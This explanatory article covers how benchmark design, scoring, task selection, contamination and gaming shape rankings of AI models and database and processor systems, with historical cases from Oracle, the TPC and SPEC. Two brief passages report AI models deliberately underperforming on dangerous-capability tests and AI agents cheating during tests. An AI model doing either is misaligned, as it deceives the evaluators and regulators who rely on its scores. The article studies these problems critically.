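# Benchmark engineering and gaming: how the design of a benchmark can favour particular systems

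## What a benchmark consists of and why its design decides the winner

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring method and rules, that people use to compare systems. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove used as a reference point for measuring heights. Engineers used benchmarks to compare processors and databases long before they were used on AI models. In the 1980s and 1990s, rival database makers fought "benchmark wars" in their marketing.

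Most of the arguments now concern AI. Developers release models along with their benchmark scores, and public leaderboards rank the models by those scores. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), benchmarks in machine learning began as a tool for deciding what to fund and became the field's main way of judging new methods. A new method now gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous score.

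Benchmark engineering is the choice of a benchmark's tasks, scoring, test conditions and rules. The term covers both good and bad design, whether or not anyone intends to favour a system. These choices are made before any system runs, and they can decide which system ranks first. Anyone who makes them, or influences the people who do, can therefore favour a system without falsifying results.

### Five sets of choices

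A benchmark's designers choose the tasks, the test conditions, how to score each task and combine the scores, who may submit results, and what the organisers publish.

One part of a benchmark's design is the choice of tasks. In SWE-bench, a widely cited coding benchmark, an AI system receives an open-source Python project and a report of a fault in it, and has to fix the fault. The researchers who run SWE-bench worked with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to make a smaller version called SWE-bench Verified. Human annotators checked each task for a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it, and 500 tasks passed. The choice of tasks can change which model ranks first, even among the strongest models. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, added two tests of office work to its Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.1, from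 the developer Anthropic, led on AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects that each span several weeks. On GDP.pdf, which consists of questions about long professional documents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2% to Fable 5.1's 26.2%.

Scoring fixes what an answer is worth, including a wrong one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to 36 language models and told them to answer only when confident. By accuracy, the plain share of correct answers, Grok 4 and GPT-5 led with 39%. The headline score was different:

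index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c counts correct answers, i incorrect ones, p partly correct ones and a abstentions. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with an index of 4.8, despite an accuracy of only 36%. GPT-5 fell because it failed to give a fully correct answer to 61% of the questions, and gave a wrong answer in 81% of those cases. That makes about 49 wrong answers per hundred questions against 39 right ones, and an index of roughly −10. The designers also chose the size of the penalty. If each wrong answer had lost a model a fifth of a point instead of a whole one, Grok 4 would still have finished ahead of Claude. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth of the 36.

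The benchmark's designers then have to combine many scores into one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the version of its index in use since November 2026, a weighted average of nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. The choice of equal weights matters a great deal to a model with uneven abilities. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science, for a total of 26.0. Artificial Analysis also reweights its tests for particular professions. In its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, AA-Briefcase makes up 30% of the index for finance and accounting, twice its share of the general index.

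Test conditions cover everything about how a system runs. The most important is the harness, the software around a model during a test, which includes its prompts, tools, retries, and limits on time and tokens (the words or word fragments that models read and write). The main SWE-bench Verified leaderboard mixes simple set-ups with elaborate ones that make several attempts and review them. SWE-bench also has a separate leaderboard that puts every model in the same minimal harness, so that people can compare the underlying models. Small settings can affect scores too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading one coding test from 60 seconds to 300 because correct but slow programs had been failing. Developers have also sometimes run different sets of tasks under the same benchmark name. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI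 ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and expects the effect on scores to be negligible.

Submission rules decide who appears in the ranking. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found that most entries came from companies, and used blog posts and LinkedIn to find out what lay behind them. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, the Verified leaderboard has since 18 November 2025 accepted only academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications, so a company with no paper can no longer enter, even if its system is better.

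Different people make these decisions, for different reasons. In *Benchmarks That Aren't Your Friends*, Jaffray (2024) distinguishes three groups that use database benchmarks: people who maintain a system and want to track its performance, buyers who want to compare products, and committees that write a standard for vendors to advertise with. A maintainer who cheats on an internal test fools only himself, but a committee has to convince strangers, so its benchmark needs far more rules. The specification of TPC-C, a standard database benchmark, runs to 132 pages. In AI, a wider range of groups write benchmarks. Academic researchers created SWE-bench. Vendors write tests too: Surge AI made GDP.pdf, and Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, made another of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. AI developers also help build the tests that rank them. OpenAI did so with SWE-bench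 Verified, and in November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new benchmark launched in partnership with Google DeepMind. People disagree about whether such arrangements are acceptable.

### One set of scores, three winners

Suppose three invented systems take the same five tests, each out of 100.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | 60 | 10 |
| Task 2 | 95 | 62 | 10 |
| Task 3 | 55 | 66 | 67 |
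| Task 4 | 50 | 66 | 67 |
| Task 5 | 50 | 60 | 61 |
| Mean | **69.0** | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| Median | 55 | **62** | 61 |
| Rivals beaten, all tasks | 4 | 5 | **6** |
| Mean without task 1 | 62.5 | **63.5** | 51.25 |

A wins comfortably by the mean because its two scores of 95 make up for three mediocre ones. The median is a system's middle score when its results are sorted, so it doesn't depend on how far above the middle those 95s are. B wins by the median, and A drops to last.

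The systems can also be ranked by how many rivals each one beats on each task. On tasks 1 and 2, A beats two rivals and B beats one. On tasks 3, 4 and 5, C beats two and B beats one. That gives C six wins, B five and A four, the reverse of their order by the mean. AI leaderboards that use a "mean win rate" report wins as a share of the possible total, which here is ten (two rivals on five tasks), so C has 0.6. C leads B by only one point on each of its three good tasks and does very badly on the other two, but a count of wins does not reflect the size of these differences.

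The choice of tasks can also change the winner. Under the mean, B leads A by one point if task 1 is left out. Changing the weights can also put B ahead, even with every task kept. If tasks 1 and 2 both test mathematics, the organisers might reasonably treat mathematics as one subject and count it for a quarter of the total, which gives A 62.5 and B 63.25.

The scores are genuine and the arithmetic is correct, but the rankings differ because each measures something different. A buyer whose work resembles the first two tasks should choose A, while one who needs to avoid a bad failure on any task would probably prefer B, whose lowest score is 60. The case for C is weak, though a salesman could truthfully advertise it as the best system on three of the five tasks.

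The example is contrived, and real rankings tend to move less, but they do move. Aigazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading* lists those two models tied at 73 under version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests and changed the weights. Under the new version, GPT-5.2 scored 50, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*. Gemini had fallen from joint first to third. A one-point gap is weak evidence that one of these models is better than another, but a leaderboard still ranks them. Other changes have little effect. When Artificial Analysis switched to a newer AI model for grading answers in August 2026, most scores moved by less than a point and the same models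 stayed on top. Design decides the winner when the leading systems have similar scores or are good at different things, and both are common at the top of AI leaderboards.

### Validity and Goodhart's law

Whether a ranking deserves belief depends on its validity, meaning whether the scores measure what the benchmark's makers claim they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks this claim into parts, using the mathematics benchmark GSM8K as an example. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model can do well on the task and still lack the ability. The paper gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A high score there would not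 predict performance on larger numbers.

The metric can also fail. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, and they would not have accepted many of them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) A pass is better evidence that a repair satisfies the tests than that a working programmer would accept it.

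Benchmark makers seldom check all this thoroughly. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% offered any evidence of validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The second figure may be more worrying for rankings, because without such estimates or tests nobody can tell whether a one-point lead is real or due to luck.

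A score that starts out valid may not stay valid. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how this happens on a leaderboard. A score may track quality well among the systems that exist when researchers first check it, but developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score. The ranked systems no longer resemble the ones the researchers checked, so the score may no longer track quality as well.

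How bad this gets depends on the flaws in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the score ever higher does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They proved that which form applies depends on the gap between score and goal, particularly on how often that gap is very large. Intuitively, if very large gaps are not especially rare, the highest scores will mostly be ones with very large gaps. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists Goodhart's law among the standard objections to benchmarks, because it is a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement, which is what a leaderboard does. A design flaw that was harmless while nobody cared about the score can become the easiest way to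 win once people compete on it.

### What depends on the scores

Benchmark scores are central to how companies release and market AI products, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). This review by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, covers about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of AI benchmarks. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. The Commission's short summary of the review, *AI benchmarking* (2025), adds that benchmarks meant to impress customers may discourage thorough self-criticism.

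VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that developers and corporate buyers follow that ranking closely, and that three of the tests the company dropped in January 2026 had long featured in AI companies' marketing. The US standards agency, NIST, expects good evaluation practice to inform decisions about buying and deploying AI, though its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also cautions that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. Jaffray repeats a second-hand story about a database customer who was getting poor results on a benchmark called YCSB. The benchmark was set to send most requests to a few popular records, to test how well the database handled that difficult load. The vendor's engineer told the customer that this setting was a mistake and spread the requests evenly. Performance improved, and the vendor made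 the sale.

Developers and regulators increasingly look to benchmarks for assurance that a model is safe. Eriksson and colleagues explain that, under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks should help to show that high-risk systems meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They should also help to decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Because that classification brings extra obligations, a developer may prefer a low score. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while performing normally on harmless tests.

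Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are currently ill-suited to be the only, or even the main, source of the assurances policymakers want. They think regulators need a standard way to judge whether a given benchmark can be trusted for a given use, rather than one standard set of tests.

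## Biased design, gaming, contamination and honest improvement

A system can come first on a benchmark because the design suits it, because its developers found a way to raise its score without improving it, because the test questions were in its training data, or because it is better. People who argue about benchmarks tend to call the first three "cheating", which is unfair to some developers and makes the problem harder to fix. The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is to ask who acted and what changed as a result.

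### Four definitions

| | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biased benchmark | The benchmark's designers | The design favours some systems for reasons unrelated to what the benchmark claims to measure |
| Benchmark gaming | A participant | The participant's score or rank rises without a matching gain in what the benchmark claims to measure |
| Contamination | Whoever assembles the training data, deliberately or not | The training data contains the benchmark's questions or answers |
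| Legitimate optimisation | A participant | The score rises and the gain carries over to real use |

Whether a benchmark is biased depends on what its makers claim it measures. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which eight companies formed in 1988 to write common database benchmarks, had such an argument over its second benchmark, TPC-B. The first, TPC-A, imitated people making simple banking transactions at terminals. TPC-B followed in 1990 with the same transaction but no terminals or network. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, recalls that companies selling servers and database software wanted this version because it was closer to what their customers bought. Opponents replied that it put less strain on the machine, so speeds would look too high and prices too low. TPC-B seems a fair enough test of database servers, but as a guide to buying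 a complete system it would have favoured a vendor with slow networking.

One crude form of gaming is to skip a benchmark's key requirements to get better results, as vendors often did with the DebitCredit test in the mid-1980s, before the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) existed. A company can also enter a different version of its product from the one it releases, as Meta did with Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. Another form is the "benchmark special", a product feature that has no real-world use and whose main purpose is to raise a benchmark result. An AI agent may also cheat during a test without its developer intending it.

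Contamination can easily happen by accident, because developers collect much of their training data from the web, where many benchmark questions also appear. Only deliberate contamination is gaming, but accidental contamination makes the score just as unreliable, because nobody can tell whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it. Some developers therefore check for overlaps. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Sameness of meaning is the hardest of these to define, because a test question whose wording, numbers and story are changed one after another becomes ordinary practice material at some point.

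Benchmarks are supposed to encourage legitimate optimisation. An optimisation made only to raise the score is still legitimate if users gain too. Hal Berenson was an engineer at DEC, a computer company with its own database, Rdb. In *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, Berenson (1993) credited competition over the TPC-A and TPC-B benchmarks with a roughly tenfold improvement since 1987 in how databases handled simple queries, recovery from failures, and reading and writing data. He thought nearly every customer's application had benefited.

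A rising score usually has several causes. The best TPC-A result went from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, a factor of 111, and Shanley accepts that real systems improved far less. Vendors had barely tuned the first systems they tested. Hardware and software then got faster, and the benchmark exposed faults that vendors fixed. Vendors also learned from each other how best to run the test. Customers benefited from the faster machines and the fixed faults, but the vendors' skill at running TPC-A had little use outside the benchmark.

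### Oracle's discrete transactions

The best-known dispute over a benchmark special began with version 7 of Oracle's database, which the company announced in mid-1992 along with impressive TPC results. Charles Levine, who worked at the rival computer maker Tandem, noted in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992) that the TPC-B score on one machine had more than doubled, from 153 transactions per second to 315. He attributed some of the increase to general improvements and a faster way of looking up accounts, but he was more interested in a new option called discrete transactions.

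When an ordinary Oracle transaction changed a record, the database saved the old value. A long query running at the same time could read that value and so get a consistent picture of the data without making anyone wait. A discrete transaction held its changes back until the end, then wrote them without saving the old values. This reduced the database's work, but a long query that needed one of those values would fail with an error.

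A discrete transaction also could not read its own changes, and it failed if it tried to use the same row twice. It could change each block of the database only once, so the programmer had to know how the records were physically arranged. TPC-A's short banking transaction barely fitted within these limits. The benchmark requires the account balance after the update, which a discrete transaction could not read back directly. Oracle's testers had to fetch it with a trigger, a small procedure that the database runs automatically when data changes.

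In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm in Massachusetts, accused Oracle of adding the discrete transactions option solely to inflate its benchmark results. According to Tech Monitor, Standish argued that the option kept just enough of the database's integrity features to run TPC-A, and that very few customers, if any, could use it in production. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which did not mention benchmark specials, and that the option suited customers who specialised in transaction processing. It also accused Standish of defamation and trade libel. Tech Monitor repeated a rumour that Tandem was backing Standish financially. If true, this gave Standish a commercial motive, but it would not change how the option worked.

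Oracle was right that it hadn't broken the written rules. Berenson, who had good reason to want a violation, wrote that several parties had searched for one and that the only formal challenge had failed. He also doubted that a ban on benchmark specials would be easy to apply. DEC's own database had tuning features that helped only with heavy updating, and he didn't consider those benchmark specials. A vendor might defend a feature by producing a customer who used it, but it was unclear how many customers would be enough. He thought much of the objection to discrete transactions was that they were so unlike the rest of Oracle's database that its customers were unlikely to want them.

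His later account, *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), is less detached. Berenson remembers being incensed because he and his colleagues couldn't think of a real application for the option, and says that DEC pushed hard for a ban. Under DEC's own rule, any feature inspired by the benchmarks had to be usable by some class of real applications. He admits that DEC still pushed the limits at every opportunity.

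The TPC passed the ban, Clause 0.2, in September 1993, and it took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. The clause prohibits products, technologies and pricing "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and which have no corresponding real-world use. Pricing matters because the TPC also ranks systems by cost for a given speed. According to a mid-1990s feature in Tech Monitor, some vendors had produced very cheap terminals just to improve that figure. Besides passing the ban, the TPC began to certify auditors, who check results before publication.

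The clause also has a standard of proof, which TPC (2010) sets out in the specification of a later benchmark, TPC-C. Judges do not need certainty, only a "clear preponderance" of evidence, and they weigh the answers to eight questions:

- Is the feature generally available, documented and supported?
- Do significant restrictions limit its use beyond TPC benchmarks?
- Does it fit poorly into the larger product?
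- Does it exploit the limited nature of the benchmark in a way that would not generally work in the market the benchmark represents?
- Does the vendor discourage its use, or fail to promote it like other products?
- Does it demand uncommon sophistication from users?
- Is the price unusual?
- Do customers in that market use it or, if it is new, is there evidence that a significant number will?

Discrete transactions do badly on several of these. They had severe restrictions, required unusual knowledge of the database's internals, and interfered with one of Oracle's main selling points, the ability to run long queries alongside updates. But the option was in the product, and Oracle's manual recommended it to sophisticated users with large databases who cared most about speed. The evidence leans towards discrete transactions being a benchmark special, though the number of real users could have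 changed that conclusion.

The TPC never had to decide, because Oracle chose not to test the option against the new clause and withdrew all its results by October 1994. Oracle may have expected to lose, or thought that an ageing benchmark wasn't worth a dispute. Berenson had called TPC-A and TPC-B obsolete more than a year earlier, because vendors had tuned their systems so well that the scores no longer helped customers choose between them.

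### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that publishes processor benchmarks, did rule on a similar case. Its SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark consists of programs in source code. The tester supplies the compiler, which translates the source code into instructions for the processor, so a better compiler means a better score.

One of the programs is xalancbmk, which converts documents from one format to another. By January 2024 SPEC had attached a notice to results that used certain versions of Intel's compiler, including a result for an xFusion server. SPEC (2023) explains in the notice that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk through a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC would publish no more results that relied on this optimisation, but it left the old ones in its database for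 historical reference.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* put the number of affected results at over 2,500 and Tom's Hardware put it at over 2,600, but SPEC's notice gives no total.

One program can noticeably affect the overall score. xFusion's server had a main score of 282, the geometric mean of its scores on ten programs (the tenth root of their product). If an optimisation makes one of the ten run 50% faster, the overall score rises by a factor of 1.5^(1/10), or about 4%. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what Intel gained, but a 4% difference could easily separate two competing servers.

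SPEC could make this ruling because its rules for CPU 2017 already required optimisations to improve the performance of a class of programs larger than the benchmark (SPEC, 2020). The tester also had to be able to claim credibly, in public, that some real applications may benefit. SPEC admits in the same rules that it is sometimes hard to distinguish exactly between an optimisation that happens to help the benchmark and one that exclusively targets it.

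In the rules for the successor, SPEC CPU 2026, SPEC makes a serious attempt to distinguish gaming from honest improvement. It defines a benchmark special as a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it does not reasonably apply to independently written real programs. SPEC first applies two objective tests. A method counts as a benchmark special if it recognises the benchmark, for example by a file name, if the compiler contains pieces of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation. A method is not a benchmark special if it speeds up at least one piece of an independent real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off.

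If a method meets both conditions or neither, the committee must use its judgement. It may consider, for instance, whether a widely used community compiler has adopted the method, or whether a suspiciously specific number in the code is also close to the best choice for some real program. Testers may still try different compiler settings on the benchmark and keep whichever work best. SPEC does not treat this as forbidden prior knowledge, although it is a way of tuning for the test.

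Judging by the published wording, Intel's optimisation looks like a clear case of using information that came from the benchmark. It is less clear who was responsible, because xFusion ran the test but Intel supplied the compiler that contained the optimisation, and xFusion may not have known about it. A definition of gaming therefore has to count suppliers as participants, since otherwise no participant might be responsible for thousands of tainted results.

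### Practising for the test

Intel's compiler exploited the exact program in the test, but AI developers can raise a score just by training a model on the same kind of question as those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) name this practice and measure its effect in *Training on the Test Task*. They do not consider it malpractice. A developer who wants a model to answer questions well will naturally train it to answer questions, and may also choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores.

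They tested 56 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then begin to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the training data. Newer models might also score higher just because their developers spent more computing power on them, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for this:

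accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used in training, c is the level below which models only guess, and r is the score they get by guessing. α is how fast accuracy rises with computing power above c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

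The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both benchmarks, which suggests that the newer models' advantage came mostly from earlier training of this kind.

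That could still be a coincidence, so they tried to produce the effect on purpose. They gave copies of the older models the practice and compared them with the originals. The copies led by about as much as newer models had led older ones, and the lead disappeared when both groups got further practice.

Another experiment helps to rule out memorised answers as the main cause. Newer models had no significant lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. These are normally scored by checking which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Rewriting the same questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed and the model picking one, produced a large gap. If the newer models had memorised these questions, they should have done better in the original format too. Dropping the multiple-choice format also removed the gap on MMLU, so newer models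 were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily have more knowledge.

Equal practice moved the 56 models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. On MMLU the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly superior to the Llama 2 and Pythia families. With equal practice, none of the three families did better than its training budget would predict.

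As a general remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors recommend that evaluators give every model the same practice before a test. They assume that nobody can reliably detect or forbid such practice. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare.

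The remedy has drawbacks, some of which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge. Evaluators need extra computing power and a large supply of suitable practice questions, which for many tasks don't exist or belong to a company. They must also be able to train the models further, which outsiders often can't do with the leading commercial ones. The pattern held on five more benchmarks and for 36 chat models, but all of these experiments long predate the current generation of models.

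Comparing models after they have all had the same practice is useful to a researcher choosing one to build on. But a customer who uses a finished model as it comes benefits from whatever practice its developer gave it, and may reasonably prefer the unadjusted score.

Researchers have since applied the idea to the wider problem that benchmarks often rank the same models differently. The rankings may differ partly because models have had different amounts of practice for each test. Other work studies training data that restates a test question in different words. Such a duplicate may help a model answer both that question and others in the same benchmark that have no duplicate, which makes contamination harder to distinguish from practice.

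Whether practice counts as gaming depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. MMLU is meant to test knowledge, and a model that scores higher because it has got better at picking from four options has not learned any more history or law. GSM8K is harder to judge because it is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, and solving 600,000 mathematics problems may well improve that. If the skill carries over to other kinds of problems, the practice was legitimate optimisation. Testing this would require problems of those other kinds.

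### Does intent matter?

Clause 0.2 states its ban in two ways that do not quite agree. The first version refers to a feature's primary purpose as well as its lack of real-world use. The next sentence omits purpose, so it covers anything that improves benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing.

Judging benchmark work by its purpose would condemn a good deal of useful engineering. Vendors improved simple queries in order to win TPC-A, for example, and customers got faster databases. Judging by purpose would also wrongly excuse people who mislead without meaning to. In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a list of bad habits in computer research, Heiser grants that misleading benchmarks are as likely to come from incompetence as from deceit, but adds that this "isn't an excuse." The offence he considers worst is selective benchmarking, the use of a biased set of tests that seems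 to prove a point when broader testing might contradict it. Readers who rely on such a comparison end up with the same wrong belief whatever the researcher intended, and the same is true of accidental contamination.

Purpose is also hard to establish in a company, where engineers, managers and the marketing department may have different reasons for the same feature. Purpose can mislead even when the vendor is open about it. Tech Monitor's article from the mid-1990s describes an option in version 7.3 of Oracle's database that most customers did not use. Oracle had added it solely to meet the conditions for running TPC-C, but complying with a benchmark's rules is hardly what people mean by cheating.

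A test by effect avoids these problems but has others. Someone must decide how much real use is enough, which was Berenson's question about one customer or ten. SPEC's answer for 2026 is definite but generous, because the real-world code that benefits can be any portion of a program. A method that made a benchmark 50% faster but sped up one small part of one real program by only 2% would pass the objective test for innocence. A test by effect can also be unfair to new features, which have no users yet, so the TPC lets vendors offer evidence of future use.

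The more serious difficulty, at least for AI, is measuring how much a model gained from particular training data. SPEC can switch off an optimisation and run the program again, but the equivalent test for a large model would be to train it again without that data, which would be enormously expensive. Giving every model equal practice puts them on the same footing without measuring what each one gained, but only where evaluators can carry it out.

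Effect still seems a better test than intent of whether a score should count, since people use scores to predict how a system will perform for them. Intent is useful as evidence, though. There is no plausible innocent reason for a compiler to check for a benchmark's file name, so SPEC can be suspicious of one that does without seeing any timings. Intent also matters for blame, because a company that cheats deliberately deserves more of it than one that bought a compiler in good faith. In the Intel case, SPEC stopped accepting the optimisation and labelled the old results. In its notice on xFusion's server, SPEC criticises the compiler but does not accuse xFusion of anything.

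## The choice of tasks

Systems have different strengths, so a benchmark's ranking depends on which tasks its designers include. This is called task selection bias. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and GPQA Diamond, which tests expert-level science. Models that do well on one usually do well on the other, but their relative strengths vary by developer. Google's models scored about 5.5 points higher in science than their coding scores would predict, and Anthropic's about 6.9 points lower. A benchmark of mostly science questions would therefore favour Google, and one of mostly coding tasks would favour Anthropic. These patterns can change quickly. Claude Opus 4.7, released after the comparison's cut-off date, did better in science than its coding score predicted.

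No benchmark can include everything people might ask a model to do, so its designers choose a sample of tasks. That sample determines how much each ability counts, even if every task has the same weight. Suppose one model scores 80 on coding tasks and 60 on science tasks, and another scores 60 and 80. On a benchmark with six coding tasks and four science tasks, the first model averages 72 and the second 68. With four coding tasks and six science tasks, the order reverses. Including six coding tasks out of ten gives coding a weight of 60%, even though nobody chose that weight directly. An ability with no tasks has a weight of zero. Any weights the designers set when they combine the scores are applied on top of these.

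The choice of questions within a single test also matters. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares models' answers on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. On MMLU-Pro, pairs of models gave different answers to between 16% and 76% of the questions. Even models with nearly equal scores got different questions right, so another selection of questions could widen the gap between their scores.

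### The Benchmark Lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), an early study by researchers at Google, ranked 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. It ranked them by mean score on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, and six different models came first. Almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another on the top three or top five places.

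Many of the 55 models were variants of one basic design, the transformer, so some of these changes were probably between models that performed almost equally well. Forty-nine of the models never came first, so the choice of four tasks could only decide which of the strong models won.

Their other three case studies had similar results. One was the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which has 19 tasks in three categories: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tests of how well a model recognises the layout of a scene. Dehghani and his co-authors ranked 32 image models and found that each category had a different winner. They also compared the ranking on each task with the overall ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was about 0.60, so roughly one pair of models in five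 was in the opposite order in the two rankings. On some tasks the correlation was negative.

On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any single task. Leaving out one task was enough to put a different model first. RL Unplugged tests systems that learn to act from recorded data. The rankings of seven systems on individual Atari games had an average correlation of about 0.49 with the overall ranking, and the figure for simulated control tasks was about 0.54.

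Dehghani and colleagues argue that the choice of tasks can also favour a class of designs. Most of the tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two pieces of text. Transformers can process both texts together, so they are well suited to this. If GLUE's makers had chosen other, equally plausible tasks, researchers might have put more work into alternatives to transformers. This is speculation, but a popular benchmark does influence which systems people build, and therefore which systems are available to test on the next benchmark.

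### Tests of the same ability

The models in those case studies are now very old, but newer ones show the same effect, at least in some fields. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) looked at benchmarks that are supposed to measure one ability. They built a search tool for 70,000 test items from more than 20 benchmark suites. A user describes a need, such as "solving puzzles", and the tool finds relevant items. For each need, they ranked eight models twice, once on a benchmark made for that need and once on the items the tool had found. They kept only needs for which human annotators had judged the items relevant on average, and they allowed for the extra noise in small samples.

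The two rankings agreed well for some needs and diverged sharply for others. Models that led on BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could drop almost to last place on related HellaSwag items, which involve completing a passage. Diddee and colleagues inspected the items and found three recurring causes. The format or scoring may differ, as it does for Hinduism. The designers may also define the ability differently. For example, one "puzzle" item involves counting coloured objects, while another involves helping a beginner with a crossword. Finally, one test may cover knowledge directly, while another covers its use in a realistic situation.

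How much the choice of tasks matters depends heavily on the field. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly ranked the models similarly, even when they tested different capabilities, but safety benchmarks often disagreed. Those that tested bias or refusal of harmful requests frequently had correlations near or below zero with others that had the same stated aim. Desai and colleagues note that "safety" may cover several unrelated things, so they do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Even so, choosing the benchmark can do more to make a particular model look safe than to make it look capable.

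*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found that eight tools for measuring bias ranked ten frontier models in very different orders. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The models might have been too similar to rank, so the researchers also tested six weaker models with larger gaps in capability. Agreement among the six tools available for those models was still only 0.11, and only two of the six rated the weaker group as more biased than the frontier group.

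Other comparisons showed partial agreement. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models. Those at the top and bottom mostly kept their places, while a finance model in the middle ranged over nine positions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that ten models' ranks at scoring vulnerabilities differed by up to five places between two cybersecurity benchmarks. The benchmarks also had incompatible scoring rules, so the choice of tasks may not explain the differences.

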